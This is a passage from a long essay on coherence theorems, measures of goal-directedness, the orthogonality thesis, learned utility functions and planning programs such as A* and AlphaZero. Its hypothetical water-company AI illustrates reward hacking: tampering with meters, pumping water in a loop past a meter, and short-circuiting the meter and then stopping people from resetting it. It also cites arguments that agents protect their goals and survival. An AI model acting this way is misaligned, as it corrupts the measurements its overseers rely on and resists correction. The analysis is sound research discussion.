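Katja Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, replies that Shah's argument concerns what is logically possible, but what matters is what is likely. She also argues that coherence is a relation between what an agent does and what it actually prefers, so an agent is not coherent just because an observer can invent a preference that fits its behaviour.

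Her example is an assistant program that offers to buy its user a gym membership for $5 a week, accepts an upgrade to $7 that adds morning classes, and then takes $1 off in return for using the gym only in the evenings. The user now pays $6 for a membership without mornings. The program's choices could be explained by a liking for talking to gym salesmen. But if it prefers its user to have a better membership and more money, and weighs these preferences differently from one offer to the next, it is wasting something it values and has a reason to change.

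Grace describes three ways this pressure could act: an agent could reform itself, its makers could correct it, or it could lose out to more coherent rivals. She expects reform to leave an agent similar to its old self but less conflicted. If it used to trade between ten and fifteen blue balls for a red one, it will more likely settle on a rate of twelve than start to value one exact sequence of red and blue balls. It will also pursue its existing goals more forcefully, because it wastes less.

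This is a good reply to anyone who thinks Shah's construction makes coherence irrelevant. But as Grace says, it doesn't establish how far agents will move in the direction it predicts. Humans have had hundreds of thousands of years to become coherent, and many still violate the independence axiom in the Allais paradox. They prefer a certain £1 million to a lottery with an 89% chance of £1 million, a 10% chance of £5 million and a 1% chance of nothing, but they also prefer a 10% chance of £5 million to an 11% chance of £1 million. These preferences violate independence because the second pair of options is the first pair with an 89% chance of £1 million removed from both sides.

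AI Impacts notes that coherence arguments apply only to things that have preferences, and Grace admits that it isn't obvious what inside a creature would count as a preference. She compares two couples in parked cars, one enjoying a chat and the other deadlocked over whether to go to the mountains or the sea. Neither car is moving, but only the second couple has a conflict that somebody might resolve. The comparison makes sense of inner preferences without tying them to a particular mechanism, since two brain circuits or two subroutines could be deadlocked in the same way as two people.

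### Simple goals, and a way to measure them

Another reply to Shah is to restrict the utility functions that count. Ronny Fernandez, in *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior*, proposes that a system is goal-directed if the shortest program that predicts its behaviour does so by modelling it as an expected utility maximiser. The twitching robot is not goal-directed by this definition, because a program that repeatedly prints "twitch" predicts it perfectly, and one that models the whole world, works out the results of every possible twitch and then picks the actual one is longer and predicts no better. A good chess program does count as goal-directed, because "it will play whatever helps it win" is a short description that predicts a lot.

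The length of a program depends on the programming language, as it did for AIXI's prior, so two people could disagree about a system by a constant number of bits. Shah replied to Fernandez that the idea matches one of his own but can't support an argument about AI risk, because the same argument would apply to laptops. Many people's best model of their laptop is that it wants something, but nobody infers that laptops will take over the world. Shah also pointed out that Fernandez had rested the argument on goal-directedness instead of utility maximisation, which is what Shah had been asking for.

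Bales agrees that the utility function needs constraints, and suggests that advanced systems might have fairly simple utility functions because these are easier to compute with. But adding an assumption about their utility functions makes the coherence argument less attractive, because its appeal was that it seemed to predict the behaviour of unknown machines from almost no assumptions.

In *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024) define a numerical measure called maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG). Like Xu and Rivera, they start from Dennett's intentional stance. MEG is how much better a system's behaviour can be predicted by supposing it has a particular goal than by assuming it acts at random.

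Their simplest case is a mouse with cheese on its left or its right, with equal probability. It runs towards the cheese 80% of the time. How strongly does its behaviour point to a desire for cheese? MacDermott and colleagues consider every level of success that a cheese-seeking mouse could have. For each level they take the most random policy that achieves it, because this adds the fewest assumptions beyond the goal. They then pick the policy that best predicts the real mouse:

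$$\mathrm{MEG}_U(\pi) = \max_{\pi' \in \Pi_U}\; \mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\sum_{D}\left(\ln \pi'(D \mid \mathrm{Pa}_D) - \ln\frac{1}{n_D}\right)\right]$$

Here $\pi$ is the mouse's actual policy, $\Pi_U$ is the set of these most random policies, $D$ is a decision, $\mathrm{Pa}_D$ is what the mouse knows when it decides, and $n_D$ is the number of options. The best prediction for this mouse is "towards the cheese with probability 0.8". Its average log probability is 0.8 ln 0.8 + 0.2 ln 0.2 = −0.50, while a coin toss scores ln ½ = −0.69. The difference is 0.19. A mouse that always finds the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum for one choice between two options, and a mouse that moves at random scores 0. (A mouse that always runs away from the cheese also scores 0.69, because the measure counts perfect avoidance as strongly as perfect pursuit.)

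If the goal is unknown, the measure takes the highest score over a class of utility functions. The investigator chooses which variables the utility may depend on, and can rule out Shah's construction by excluding the system's own actions. A utility function that rewards twitching then can't raise a twitching robot's score, and the robot scores exactly zero with respect to anything its twitches can't affect, such as the water supply.

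MacDermott and colleagues tested the measure on a 4-by-10 grid, where an agent has to reach a goal square without being blown off a cliff. As they made the agent's moves more random, its score fell towards zero. When they enlarged the goal region, the score for the true goal fell even for an agent that played optimally, because success at an easy task is weaker evidence of trying. But the score for an unknown goal stayed high, because the agent always went to the nearest goal squares and so seemed to want only those.

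This last result would matter a great deal for the water company, because an observer could easily conclude that the program's goal is contracts with one region, when its goal is water and that region is merely convenient. MacDermott and colleagues also prove more generally that an agent that can affect a distant target only through intermediate variables looks at least as goal-directed towards those variables as towards the target. If a program has a goal for 2060 and can affect 2060 only through the state of the world next year, it therefore looks at least as goal-directed towards next year's state as towards 2060's.

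MEG also has practical limits, because the investigator must be able to run different policies in the environment and the calculation may be intractable for large problems. Two almost identical policies can get very different scores if one early choice leads them into different situations. MacDermott and colleagues think that looking inside a system might work better, if researchers knew how to identify its algorithms. For now, MEG makes the behavioural claim specific enough to be false of a system, but a high score is compatible with any machinery that produces the right choices.

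### Preferences with gaps

Elliott Thornley disputes an earlier step. In *There are no coherence theorems* (2023), he collects claims by AI safety researchers that theorems show agents waste resources unless they act like expected utility maximisers, and argues that no such theorem exists. The von Neumann-Morgenstern theorem doesn't involve losses. Dutch book arguments show that someone with inconsistent probabilities will accept bets that guarantee a loss, but they constrain beliefs, not preferences. The complete class theorem comes closest. It shows that a policy avoids domination only if it maximises expected utility for some assignment of probabilities, but its proof assumes complete and transitive preferences.

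Completeness is the weak assumption, because an agent can lack a preference between two things without being indifferent between them. Thornley's example is a choice between a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album. If you were indifferent, adding a dollar to the egg would make you prefer it to the album. If you still have no preference after the dollar is added, you have a preferential gap, and no single utility function can represent your preferences. It would have to assign the album the same utility as both the egg alone and the egg with a dollar, even though you prefer the egg with a dollar to the egg alone.

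There is a proposed money pump for this as well. Let A be the egg with a dollar, A⁻ the egg alone, and B the album. The agent owns A and is willing to swap it for B, since it doesn't prefer A. Then it is willing to swap B for A⁻, since it doesn't prefer B. It ends up with the egg without the dollar, when it could have kept both.

But the agent's preferences don't force it to make both swaps. Thornley suggests that it never choose an option worse than one it has already turned down. After giving up A, it would then refuse A⁻ and keep the album. He shows that this rule never requires the agent to act against its preferences, provided that its strict preferences are transitive, it knows which trades are coming and it can reason backwards from them. Such an agent gives up A only if it can still reach something that isn't worse than A, so the rule always leaves it an option. The rule also can't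 make it pass over B for something worse. If the rule forbids B, then B is worse than A, so anything worse than B is also worse than A and also forbidden.

Yudkowsky replied in the comments that he would supply the missing axioms himself. Whenever an agent had no preference between two goods, he would swap them in whichever direction helped to complete a cycle, and the agent would have no grounds to object. This would secure completeness and transitivity, so the complete class theorem would yield a coherence theorem. Thornley answered that an agent following the rule Thornley proposed does object, because it remembers what it gave up. Yudkowsky also asked for a concrete example of a powerful agent that is incoherent but not dominated, and complained that a rock also escapes domination, by having no preferences. Thornley replied that one can treat a rock as indifferent between all options,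 which makes its preferences complete, whereas an agent that prefers A to A⁻ and has a preferential gap between each of them and B has incomplete preferences.

Thornley is right on the narrow point, since Yudkowsky's money pump assumes an agent that forgets. But the rule has drawbacks. The agent has to keep a record of the options it has refused, and without foresight it may give up A and then find that everything left is worse. It also avoids being a maximiser only if outcomes exclude the path that led to them, because Shah's construction shows that any policy, including this one, maximises some utility function over histories. Other commenters objected that an agent with one gap in its preferences hardly differs from a maximiser. Thornley agreed, but said that agents with many gaps could behave quite differently.

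*A simple toy coherence theorem* gives a small positive result that falls between the two positions. It considers a policy that leads from each starting point to some final state. If the policy's choices between final states never form a cycle, one can sort the states into an order, and the policy is optimal when each state's value is its position in that order. If the policy never has to choose between two states, its behaviour doesn't determine their order. Several features of the theorem don't generalise.

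These arguments give us reason to doubt that other designs will turn into programs like the water company's. They don't count against that program itself, whose preferences are complete by design because every outcome has a number of litres.

### Is it worth avoiding every sure loss?

Bales doubts the premise that advanced AI will be immune to money pumps. He also finds a gap in the argument for the continuity axiom, because nobody has a money pump against agents that violate it. The closest argument describes an agent that would pay a penny to avoid a 10% risk of some disaster, a 1% risk, a 0.01% risk, or any smaller risk. The agent gets a lower risk for each penny, even if paying it may look foolish. An AI that regarded infinite suffering as infinitely bad might choose this way deliberately.

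(On completeness, Bales suspects that the money pump succeeds for his purpose of predicting behaviour, and so parts company with Thornley, though he doesn't argue the point at length.)

His main argument is that the drawbacks of full immunity to exploitation outweigh its benefits. For example, suppose three directors vote on where to drill. Alice ranks the sites Z, X, Y, Bob ranks them X, Y, Z, and Carol ranks them Y, Z, X. By majority vote, the board prefers X to Y, Y to Z, and Z to X, a cycle that others could exploit. Many company boards still vote by majority despite fierce competition, so presumably such exploitation is rare or voting has advantages that make up for it.

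A money pump also harms an agent only if somebody operates it, and that person must know the agent's preferences and own the right goods. Someone who wants to steal from the water company has easier methods, such as forging an invoice, that work just as well on a perfect maximiser.

However, effort spent on making preferences consistent could have gone into something more useful, such as understanding the bond market. Making them consistent can even be bad by the agent's own standards. Suppose an AI prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, and designs a successor that prefers A to C. The successor will pay to swap C for A, which its designer will see as paying for something worse.

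The largest obstacle is computation. If the description of the world is detailed enough, exact maximisation is intractable, meaning that it takes more computation than any realistic computer could do. Bales reports an argument that this applies even to an agent that only behaves as if it maximised, since an agent that always makes the optimal choice must somehow have solved the same intractable problem. He thinks this refutation goes too far. An agent can use a coarser description of the world, approximate the best choice, or maximise only in the situations it is likely to meet. But an agent that does any of these won't be an exact maximiser.

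Bales still thinks that the pressure to avoid losses will probably bring advanced systems closer to expected utility maximisation than they would otherwise be, mostly in common situations and where exploitation is a real danger. Grace reaches a similar conclusion. I expect this pressure to affect a trading program more than it affects a board of directors.

### The same choices from different machinery

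All of these arguments are about behavioural maximisers. Bales sets aside the stronger claim that an advanced system would be an explicit maximiser, because the claim that it would be a behavioural one is enough to predict its behaviour. The difference between the two claims is decisive for the question of how to build such an agent.

Yudkowsky gives the example of Robert, a hospital administrator who wants to save as many lives as possible on a fixed budget. If Robert pays $1,000,000 for one child's liver transplant and turns down dialysis machines that would save three lives for $100,000 each, he could save more people by moving the money. Once no such improvement is left, his choices fit some consistent price per life, leaving aside options too large for his budget. If he accepts every option below $500,000 a life, rejects every option above $600,000, and has none in between, a price of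 $510,000 describes his choices as well as $590,000 does. Robert may have neither number in mind; he may think it obscene to price a life, and rearrange the budget until he can't find a way to save anyone else.

A ball on a hillside is a more extreme case. It loses energy to friction, so it can't keep rolling in circles, and an observer can rank its resting places by height. The ranking is consistent, but the ball doesn't compare anything or plan a route.

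The axioms constrain only preferences between lotteries, so a trained network with good habits could satisfy them over the situations it meets as well as a planner could. A compact machine may still have to calculate expected utilities to choose consistently across millions of new situations, because a table of answers would be too large to build and calculating expected utilities is the obvious general method. But that is a claim about which algorithms are efficient, and it needs evidence about algorithms.

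Coherent choices don't show whether an agent is brain-like, in any sense of the term. Neurons and chips can both produce transitive choices. An agent can learn its preferences or have them from the start, and it can prefer water to money because it is thirsty or because a programmer set that preference. Bales cites evidence that many animals come closer to satisfying the axioms than humans do, so drives and a body evidently don't prevent approximate coherence, and the proofs don't require them either.

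Coherence arguments therefore help the builder of the water company's program very little. The theorem applies to an agent that already has a preference between any two lotteries, including lotteries over droughts, lawsuits and rival suppliers that nobody has thought of yet. It converts those preferences into a utility function, but somebody or some process has to supply them first.

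## Where the utility function would come from

The design Millidge sketches would work much the same whoever supplied the preferences. The program updates its estimate of the state of the world from its sensors, uses its world model to predict the result of each possible plan, and carries out the plan whose predicted result has the highest utility. If an engineer replaces the utility function that counts litres with one that counts bricks, the program will use the same sensors, world model and planner to maximise the number of bricks.

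### Any goal with any level of intelligence

The general claim behind this picture is the orthogonality thesis, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom stated and named in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). On this thesis, almost any level of intelligence could in principle be combined with almost any final goal, meaning a goal the agent pursues for its own sake. Intelligence here means skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends.

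An evolved alien would probably care about food, injury and its young, but an artificial mind need not care about any of them. Its only goal might be to count the grains of sand on the island of Boracay, to calculate digits of pi, or to fill the future with paperclips. Bostrom thinks an AI with a simple goal like these would be easier to create than one with human values.

A sufficiently intelligent agent might not discover what is truly worth doing, or might not change its goal if it did. If David Hume was right that beliefs alone can't motivate anyone, the discovery wouldn't be enough to change the goal, but Bostrom doesn't rely on Hume. An agent might know all the moral facts and still have a stronger desire for paperclips, or it might plan very well and lack whatever faculty grasps moral facts. Derek Parfit imagined a man who doesn't mind any pain that will fall on a future Tuesday. He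 may be irrational, but he could still be very good at planning his life around that preference.

The thesis has limits. A very simple system can't hold a very complicated goal, and an intelligent agent with an urgent desire to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long. Bostrom also says in a footnote that the thesis is about logical possibility and doesn't imply that people who knew how to build a superintelligence could easily give it the goal they wanted. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) restates the thesis as the claim that an AI's skill at reasoning about means doesn't guarantee that it will want human welfare, or anything else in particular. Some defenders hold a stronger version, which adds that an agent with a strange goal needs no twisted or inefficient design, because the only extra difficulty is working out how to achieve the goal.

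In *Orthogonality is expensive*, Millidge distinguishes orthogonality in design, where people can build an agent for any goal, from orthogonality at runtime, where a single agent can switch between arbitrary goals while it operates. The water company needs only orthogonality in design, since its goal never changes.

*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) calls the separation of intelligence from values highly unrealistic, because what an organism learns depends on what it needs to survive and flourish, so evolved intelligence is full of values from the start. This is a reasonable description of animals, but engineers don't have to repeat evolution. The argument does count against easily switching a program's utility function at runtime. A program that has spent ten years working on water supply will have detailed concepts of pumps and aquifers but only vague ones of opera, so it would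 have a lot to learn before it could do well on a utility function about opera.

### From AIXI to machines that people could build

In *General Purpose Intelligence*, Stuart Armstrong defends a narrower version of the thesis, that highly intelligent agents can exist with more or less any final goal, as long as the goal isn't too complex and doesn't refer to the agent's own intelligence. A goal that takes the agent twenty years to check would be too complex. He counts an agent as having a goal if it achieves similar outcomes from very different starting positions. By this definition, a machine that ends up making ice cream whatever happens has making ice cream as one of its goals.

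His argument starts from AIXI. For any measurable goal, someone can reward AIXI when the world meets the goal and give it no reward otherwise. AIXI will then pursue that goal with all its power.

AIXI can't exist, so Armstrong next imagines a similar agent, with unlimited resources, whose task is to design a machine that could exist in our universe and would pursue the same goal. That machine would pursue the goal as effectively as is physically possible. It doesn't matter that the designer can't exist, because the machine can exist if there is a design for the designer to find.

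Anyone who rejects this conclusion has to say that there is some goal that no efficient real-world algorithm can have. A human society then could not build an algorithm with that goal, however badly it wanted to, even with a million years and huge resources, and no form of training or evolution could produce one either. A rich society that devoted itself to the goal would also be unable to achieve it. Armstrong finds these claims extraordinarily strong, and says the last runs counter to everything we know about human nature.

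This argument makes it hard to believe that some goals are impossible for intelligent agents, but it gives much less evidence about how those agents would work inside. The imaginary designer can use anything that helps, including living neurons, learned values or a fear of death. The most familiar evidence, that people can devote themselves to almost anything, also comes from creatures with brains.

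The same is true of much of the case for machines that people could build. Armstrong argues that if people can build human-level AI at all, they can build it with a very wide range of goals. This is trivially true of an agent whose program contains a separate utility function, since they can replace the function. Many designs have no separate utility function, so he adds methods that work without one. People could copy a particular human's mind in software, then use rewards to make its goals more extreme. Or they could take an AI that values its own survival and attach a simple monitor that erases it unless it makes progress on a measurable goal they choose. These methods widen the range of goals by relying on human motives or an instinct for self-preservation, which a builder might have hoped to leave out.

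Armstrong's argument for AI beyond the human level relies on an oracle, a superintelligent system that accurately answers questions about the results of actions. If people can build one, they can connect it to a human-level AI with any goal, which will query it about each option and choose the best. This is the modular picture again, with the oracle as the world model. The AI still needs a way to identify the best predicted result, and in a footnote he sets aside the problem of how to measure a goal.

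### The missing utility oracle

The planner needs a function that can give a consistent number to any state of the world it might consider. Millidge calls this a utility oracle, and thinks nobody can write one by hand for most of the goals people would want an AI to have. He says he can't prove this, so he asks what it would take to write one for a paperclipper, an agent that wants as many paperclips as possible in the far future. The output is clearly the number of paperclips, but the input is hard to define.

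Suppose the input is what the agent currently observes. The designers then need to know what a region of space full of paperclips would look like through its sensors. The function would also count only the clips in view. An agent looking at a thousand clips would score 1,000, but its score would drop to zero when it turned round to operate the machine that makes more, so it would do best to keep looking at the clips it has forever. Its sensors may also change. A second camera could double the count with no new clips, and if the agent's only camera went offline for repairs, the count would fall to zero.

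If the utility function scores the entire record of observations, as in Wyeth and Hutter's generalised AIXI, it can still count paperclips the agent saw yesterday. But some of them may have rusted since, and to account for that, the designer ends up writing a second world model by hand inside the utility function.

The other option is to score the agent's own estimate of the state of the world. This estimate can include paperclips that are out of sight, and if the sensors change, the agent can learn how the new signals relate to it. But the function then has to refer to whatever represents paperclips inside the agent. If the agent learns its world model, this may be a pattern spread over millions of numbers that doesn't exist yet when the designer writes the function. Millidge points out that the designer would have to understand a superintelligence's internal representations in advance.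 The agent might also revise its concepts later, and the function would then refer to something else or to nothing.

Chess and Go avoid most of this trouble because their rules define the pieces and what counts as a win. A program that plans still needs a hand-written or learned estimate of the value of unfinished positions. Calculating pi is the closest to chess of Bostrom's simple goals, because arithmetic defines which digits are correct. His goals involving sand and paperclips are simple only for an agent that can already recognise these objects.

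Millidge concludes that a capable agent will have to learn its utility function. This function, $u_\theta(x)$, assigns a utility to a state of the world $x$, and training adjusts its parameters $\theta$ to fit example states labelled with utilities. The examples come from the environment or from human designers. An explicit maximiser needs this function more than other designs do because it has to score futures that nobody has seen when it plans, whereas a program that runs on habit only has to judge situations it has been in. Because the function is learned, the agent's experience can change what it wants. Millidge thinks this would make the agent much more like a human, since humans also form their values from noisy and incomplete evidence.

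A maximiser that learned its utility function from labelled examples would be more like a human only in how it learns, and the examples would take the place of a human's innate drives. Whether a brain learns its values in the same way is a separate question.

### When the agent's concepts change

In *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, Peter de Blanc (2011) studied what happens to a goal when an agent replaces its ontology, the set of things and states in its model of the world. Suppose an agent knows only classical physics and wants to keep a room at a certain temperature, which its programmers have defined by the movement of atoms. Then it learns quantum physics, in which atoms aren't fundamental or even clearly defined objects. Its utility function no longer assigns a value to any state, so the agent can't plan until something resolves this.

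Arbital's *Ontology identification problem* considers an agent that should make as much diamond as possible, and describes two difficulties. First, the programmers may not know what diamonds ultimately consist of. They can define carbon by its six protons and a proton by its quarks, but quarks may consist of something nobody has discovered. Second, even if the programmers know exactly what diamonds are, they may be unable to find them in the agent's model. Nobody has a solution, even for a program with unlimited computing power. The water company could face a milder version of this problem if it discovered a contaminant that nobody knew about when it started. Its old rule for "clean" wouldn't settle whether water with that contaminant counts as clean.

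De Blanc proposes to translate the old utility function into the new ontology. For each new state $s$, a map $\phi$ gives the probability that it corresponds to each old state $s'$, and the new utility is the average of the old ones:

$$U_1(s) = \sum_{s'} \phi(s' \mid s)\,U_0(s')$$

To find the map, a program searches for translations in both directions that make each model reproduce the other as closely as possible. If it translates a state from the new model into the old one, predicts there what an action will do, and translates the result back, the answer should be close to what the new model predicts directly. The two models' predictions of what the agent will see should also match.

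De Blanc's test case is an agent in a corridor that it believes has four squares. It can move left or right, it can see only whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither, and it wants to stand at the right end. Then it discovers that there are five squares. De Blanc ran a simple search ten times and took the best map between the old corridor and the new one. This map matches the new ends with the old ends, and splits the new middle square almost equally between the two old inner squares. The right end keeps a utility of 1 and every other square has 0, so the agent still goes to the right end, as most people would expect.

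If the agent had wanted to stand in the third of the four squares instead, the same map would give the new fourth square a utility of 1 and the new third square 0.496, so the agent would go to the fourth. That would be right if its programmers meant "next to the right end" and wrong if they meant "third from the left", and no one could tell which they meant from the structure of the two models.

De Blanc calls the method ad hoc. It works only for models with a finite number of states, it assumes that the agent's sensors and actions stay the same, and it takes too much computation for large models. Still, the example shows that a goal can survive a change of concepts when the old and new models have a similar structure. "Water" would probably survive such changes better than "happiness", because what counts as water depends less on what humans value.

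### Utility functions defined on a learned model

Hibbard's *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) assumes that the agent must learn its world model, and defines the utility function in terms of that model. This is meant to prevent self-delusion, in which an agent tampers with its own observations to get a high score. If the water program scores meter readings, it could raise its score by putting a magnet on the meter. The magnet wouldn't help if the program instead scored the amount of water its model infers from the readings, because an accurate model would predict that the magnet changes the reading and not the water. Hibbard says the approach won't work in every conceivable environment but should work in the physical world.

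*Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (2016) replies that scoring states of the world instead of observations does not necessarily stop an agent from tampering with its sensors. A full description of the state includes any tampering, so a state's utility can be defined as the reward the agent would read there after its tampering. An agent with this function does best by fixing the reading at its maximum. Hibbard answered in private correspondence that his functions are different in spirit, which seems fair, since he wants them to be about things outside the agent. But someone still has to identify the right things in a model that no person wrote.

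In *Ethical Artificial Intelligence*, Hibbard (2014) explains why this will get harder. A passenger's model of the world easily covers a self-driving car's model of streets and traffic, so humans can specify in detail how the car should respond to a cyclist. Hibbard then imagines a server that talks to every customer of a large corporation and learns how they all influence one another. No human brain could hold or check the resulting model of society, so the chief executive gives up and tells the server to maximise profits. Hibbard also argues that no set of rules can adequately describe human values, so AI systems should learn them statistically. He defends utility functions, but his view of where they have to come from is close to Millidge's.

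A learned utility function can still be a fixed objective. Engineers could train the function, stop the training, and put a fixed planner around the result, perhaps with some loss of efficiency. The agent would then be an explicit maximiser in the full sense, and the training would be part of how people built it. But a company that lasts until 2060 has to keep learning about the world. If its concepts change while its utility function stays fixed, it has de Blanc's problem, and if the utility function keeps learning too, experience can change the goal.

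### How a planner exploits a learned utility function

A learned utility function is usually most accurate for states like its training examples, and it can be badly wrong about others. These errors may never affect a program that runs on habit. But a planner searches for the plan with the highest score, and a plan can score highly either because it is good or because the function overrates it. Millidge therefore describes the planner as, in effect, an adversary to the function.

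Suppose, as an invented example, that the water company can consider ordinary plans, which resemble the training examples, and strange plans, which don't. Every ordinary plan would really deliver 100 million litres, and every strange plan would deliver nothing. The function's errors are independent and follow a bell curve, with a standard deviation of 2 million litres for ordinary plans and 25 million for strange ones.

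| Plans considered | Really delivered (million litres) | Highest estimate to expect (million litres) |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 ordinary plans | 100 | 106 |
| 1,000 strange plans | 0 | 81 |
| 1,000,000 strange plans | 0 | 122 |

A planner that considers the ordinary plans and a thousand strange ones will usually pick an ordinary plan and deliver the water. If it considers a million strange plans, it will usually pick a strange one and deliver nothing, so the more powerful search makes the company worse at its purpose. Errors in the world model have the same effect, because the planner also favours plans whose results the model predicts too optimistically.

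Millidge thinks this would make the agent incoherent, because its actions would follow noise in the utility function rather than any consistent alien goal. On this view, the function's accuracy would limit how powerfully the agent could optimise. One reply is that choosing the action with the highest expected utility is coherent whatever the function is. If a learned function breaks down so badly that it depends only on the sensor readings, the result is an agent like AIXI, which is consistent.

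Both outcomes seem possible, and a lot depends on whether the function's errors stay the same. Suppose it overrates any water that passes a meter, because in all its examples metered water went on to customers. The agent might build a loop of pipe and pump the same water past the meter forever. This goal is strange but stable, and pursuing it on a large scale would take money, electricity and legal help. Now suppose that engineers keep correcting the function and that each correction creates a new error somewhere else. The agent starts on the loop, drops it for a scheme to relabel empty bottles, and then drops that too. Every choice maximises the current function, but the agent never finishes anything. Even a function that never changed could cause similar trouble if it gave very different scores to almost identical states, since a small change in the agent's predictions would then change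 its whole plan.

A learned utility function can also make an agent less capable. If the agent does badly at first, the function may learn to rate everything as bad, and the agent then has no reason to try the actions that would have worked.

Designers can restrain the planner. Millidge mentions penalising plans that depart too far from an earlier, trusted policy, and having the agent track how uncertain its utility function is instead of just taking the highest score. These precautions would probably make the water company more useful, but they would also make it less of a maximiser, because it would sometimes reject the plan its utility function rated highest.

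### A goal that is hard to install, or an agent that is hard to build

Millidge's argument gives good support to the claim that people would find it hard to install a goal of their choice, which Bostrom already allows for in a footnote. Millidge doesn't go as far as claiming that people would find it hard to build a capable maximiser at all, whatever its goal. He accepts that people could build agents with fixed and badly specified utility functions, and that these agents might even take over the world. He says the likelihood of this depends on how much a mangled utility function harms an agent's abilities.

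A builder who doesn't mind what the agent maximises needs no utility oracle. A function that adds up the readings from one meter, or the balance of one bank account, takes a line of code and involves no concept of water. AIXI's reward is a number of this kind. The resulting agent would be an explicit maximiser, though of something nobody wanted for its own sake.

How capable the agent would be depends partly on how easily it can get a high reading. If it can raise the reading only by supplying water, it has to be good at supplying water, but if it can easily short-circuit the meter, it doesn't need that skill. It may still need to be very capable afterwards to keep the meter running and stop anyone from resetting it. Bostrom argues that agents with a wide range of long-term goals have reasons to survive and to protect those goals.

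An easy trick does more damage if the agent discovers it during training. Suppose engineers train the water program from scratch on the meter reading and it learns to short-circuit the meter in the first week. It then has a perfect score and gains nothing by learning about loans, droughts or lawsuits. The engineers could instead train the world model and the planner on other tasks and add the utility function at the end. This would work only if the planner could run a company to maximise a number it had never pursued before.

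## Search and planning programs that already maximise

For decades, planners have been able to maximise whatever number their designers choose, as long as the world they plan in is small enough. The table lists five, ordered by how much they learn.

| Program | Objective | World model | Search | Evaluation | Brain-like in |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A* | Shortest route | Supplied map | Extends the most promising partial route | Hand-written | Nothing |
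| Deep Blue | Win at chess | Supplied rules | Tree search with pruning | Hand-written | Nothing |
| AlphaZero | Win at chess, shogi or Go | Supplied rules | Monte Carlo tree search | Learned | Learning |
| MuZero | Win, or score points | Learned | Monte Carlo tree search | Learned | Learning |
| DreamerV3 | Collect a task's rewards | Learned | None when it acts | Learned | Learning |

All five programs run on silicon chips. None has anything like hunger or fear, or a body to maintain. "Learning" in the last column means the program improves by trial, error and reward, as animals do, though the details may differ a lot.

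### A* and the shortest road

A* (pronounced "A-star") finds the shortest route between two points on a map. Suppose the water company has to send a tanker to a village. For each partial route, the program adds the distance covered so far, $g$, to an estimate of the distance left, $h$:

$$f = g + h$$

The estimate must never be too high, so the program can use the straight-line distance. If one partial route has covered 10 km and ends 25 km from the village, its $f$ is 35. If another has covered 18 km and ends 12 km away, its $f$ is 30, and the program extends that one first. It stops when it has a complete route no longer than the $f$ of any partial route. If the complete route is 33 km long and every partial route has an $f$ of at least 33, extending them can't produce a shorter route.

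The route-finding algorithm A* explicitly maximises a utility function that subtracts one for every kilometre, and the route it returns is provably the best. But it has to keep unfinished routes in memory, and their number can grow exponentially with the length of the route.

### A decision in a small game

Chess is harder because an opponent makes every second move. Suppose a game is nearly over and the program can play A or B. The opponent has two replies to each, and after each reply the program has two possible final moves. A win is worth 1, a draw 0 and a loss −1.

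| Program's move and opponent's reply | Results of the two last moves | Better result |
|---|---|---|
| A, then reply 1 | 1, 0 | 1 |
| A, then reply 2 | −1, −1 | −1 |
| B, then reply 1 | 0, −1 | 0 |
| B, then reply 2 | −1, 0 | 0 |

The program works backwards from the end, as in AIXI's equation. On its last turn it will take the better result, which is shown in the right-hand column. The opponent wants the program to lose, so it will answer A with reply 2, which makes A worth −1. B is worth 0 whichever reply the opponent picks, so the program plays B and gets a draw.

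Programmers call this method minimax. It calculates expected utility by giving the opponent's best reply a probability of 1. Against a beginner who finds reply 2 only one time in ten, A would have an expected utility of 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−1) = 0.8, and a maximiser using these probabilities would play A.

The program doesn't have to look at all eight endings. If it examines B first, the search has established a score of at least 0. When it then finds that reply 2 makes A worth −1, it can skip reply 1, because nothing there can make A better than B. This shortcut, called alpha-beta pruning, never changes the value of the best move, but it doesn't make chess small enough to search to the end. With 30 legal moves a turn, a game of 80 turns has about $10^{118}$ possible continuations.

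IBM's Deep Blue therefore stopped its search partway through and scored the positions it had reached. It lost 4–2 to the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1996, and beat him 3½–2½ in 1997 on a machine with 480 custom chess chips. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) describes this kind of scoring in Stockfish, a later champion program, and says Deep Blue's architecture was very similar. Programmers and strong players choose features of a position, such as the pieces left, the safety of the king and the structure of the pawns, and give each one a weight, and the score is the weighted sum. The score is accurate only when no captures or checks are pending, so the program first plays those out.

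Deep Blue is good evidence that a machine can plan better than any human in at least one demanding field without being brain-like in any of the four senses. But people supplied nearly all its chess knowledge, and Silver and colleagues say that applying such programs to other problems takes a lot more human work.

### AlphaZero learns to judge a position

AlphaZero, from the AI company DeepMind, has a neural network in place of the hand-written score. The network takes a position $s$ and outputs a probability for each move, $\mathbf{p}$, and an estimate of the game's expected result, $v$, between −1 and 1. It starts with random parameters and learns only by playing against itself. After each game, training adjusts the parameters $\theta$ to reduce

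$$l = (z - v)^2 - \boldsymbol{\pi}^{\top}\log\mathbf{p} + c\lVert\theta\rVert^2$$

Here $z$ is the game's result and $\boldsymbol{\pi}$ gives the share of the search that went to each move. If the network valued a position at 0.2 and the player went on to win, the first term is (1 − 0.2)² = 0.64. With an estimate of 0.9, it would be 0.01. The second term is smallest when the network's move probabilities match what the search found, so the network learns to predict which moves a long search would favour without running one. The last term keeps the parameters small.

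In the small game above, a trained network could score the four positions after the opponent's reply without using any endings. Suppose the scores are 0.8, −0.7, 0.1 and −0.1, in the order of the table. Then A is worth −0.7 and B −0.1, so the program still plays B.

If the network wrongly gives 0.2 to the position after A and reply 2, A looks better, so the program chooses it and loses. Searching one move further would prevent this mistake, because both last moves lose. In chess, a deeper search can replace estimates with real results. The water company's planner can't check its estimates this way, because it has no rule for working out how a lawsuit will end.

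AlphaZero approximates the minimax calculation using Monte Carlo tree search, as MC-AIXI-CTW does. In each simulated continuation, it favours moves that its network gives a high probability, that have scored well so far, or that it has rarely tried. A move's value is the average over the simulations that included it. As the simulated opponent chooses reply 2 more often, the average for A falls and more of the simulations go to B. The program then plays the move it has simulated most often. Apart from these details, it is still an explicit maximiser, because it chooses moves by calculating their expected results.

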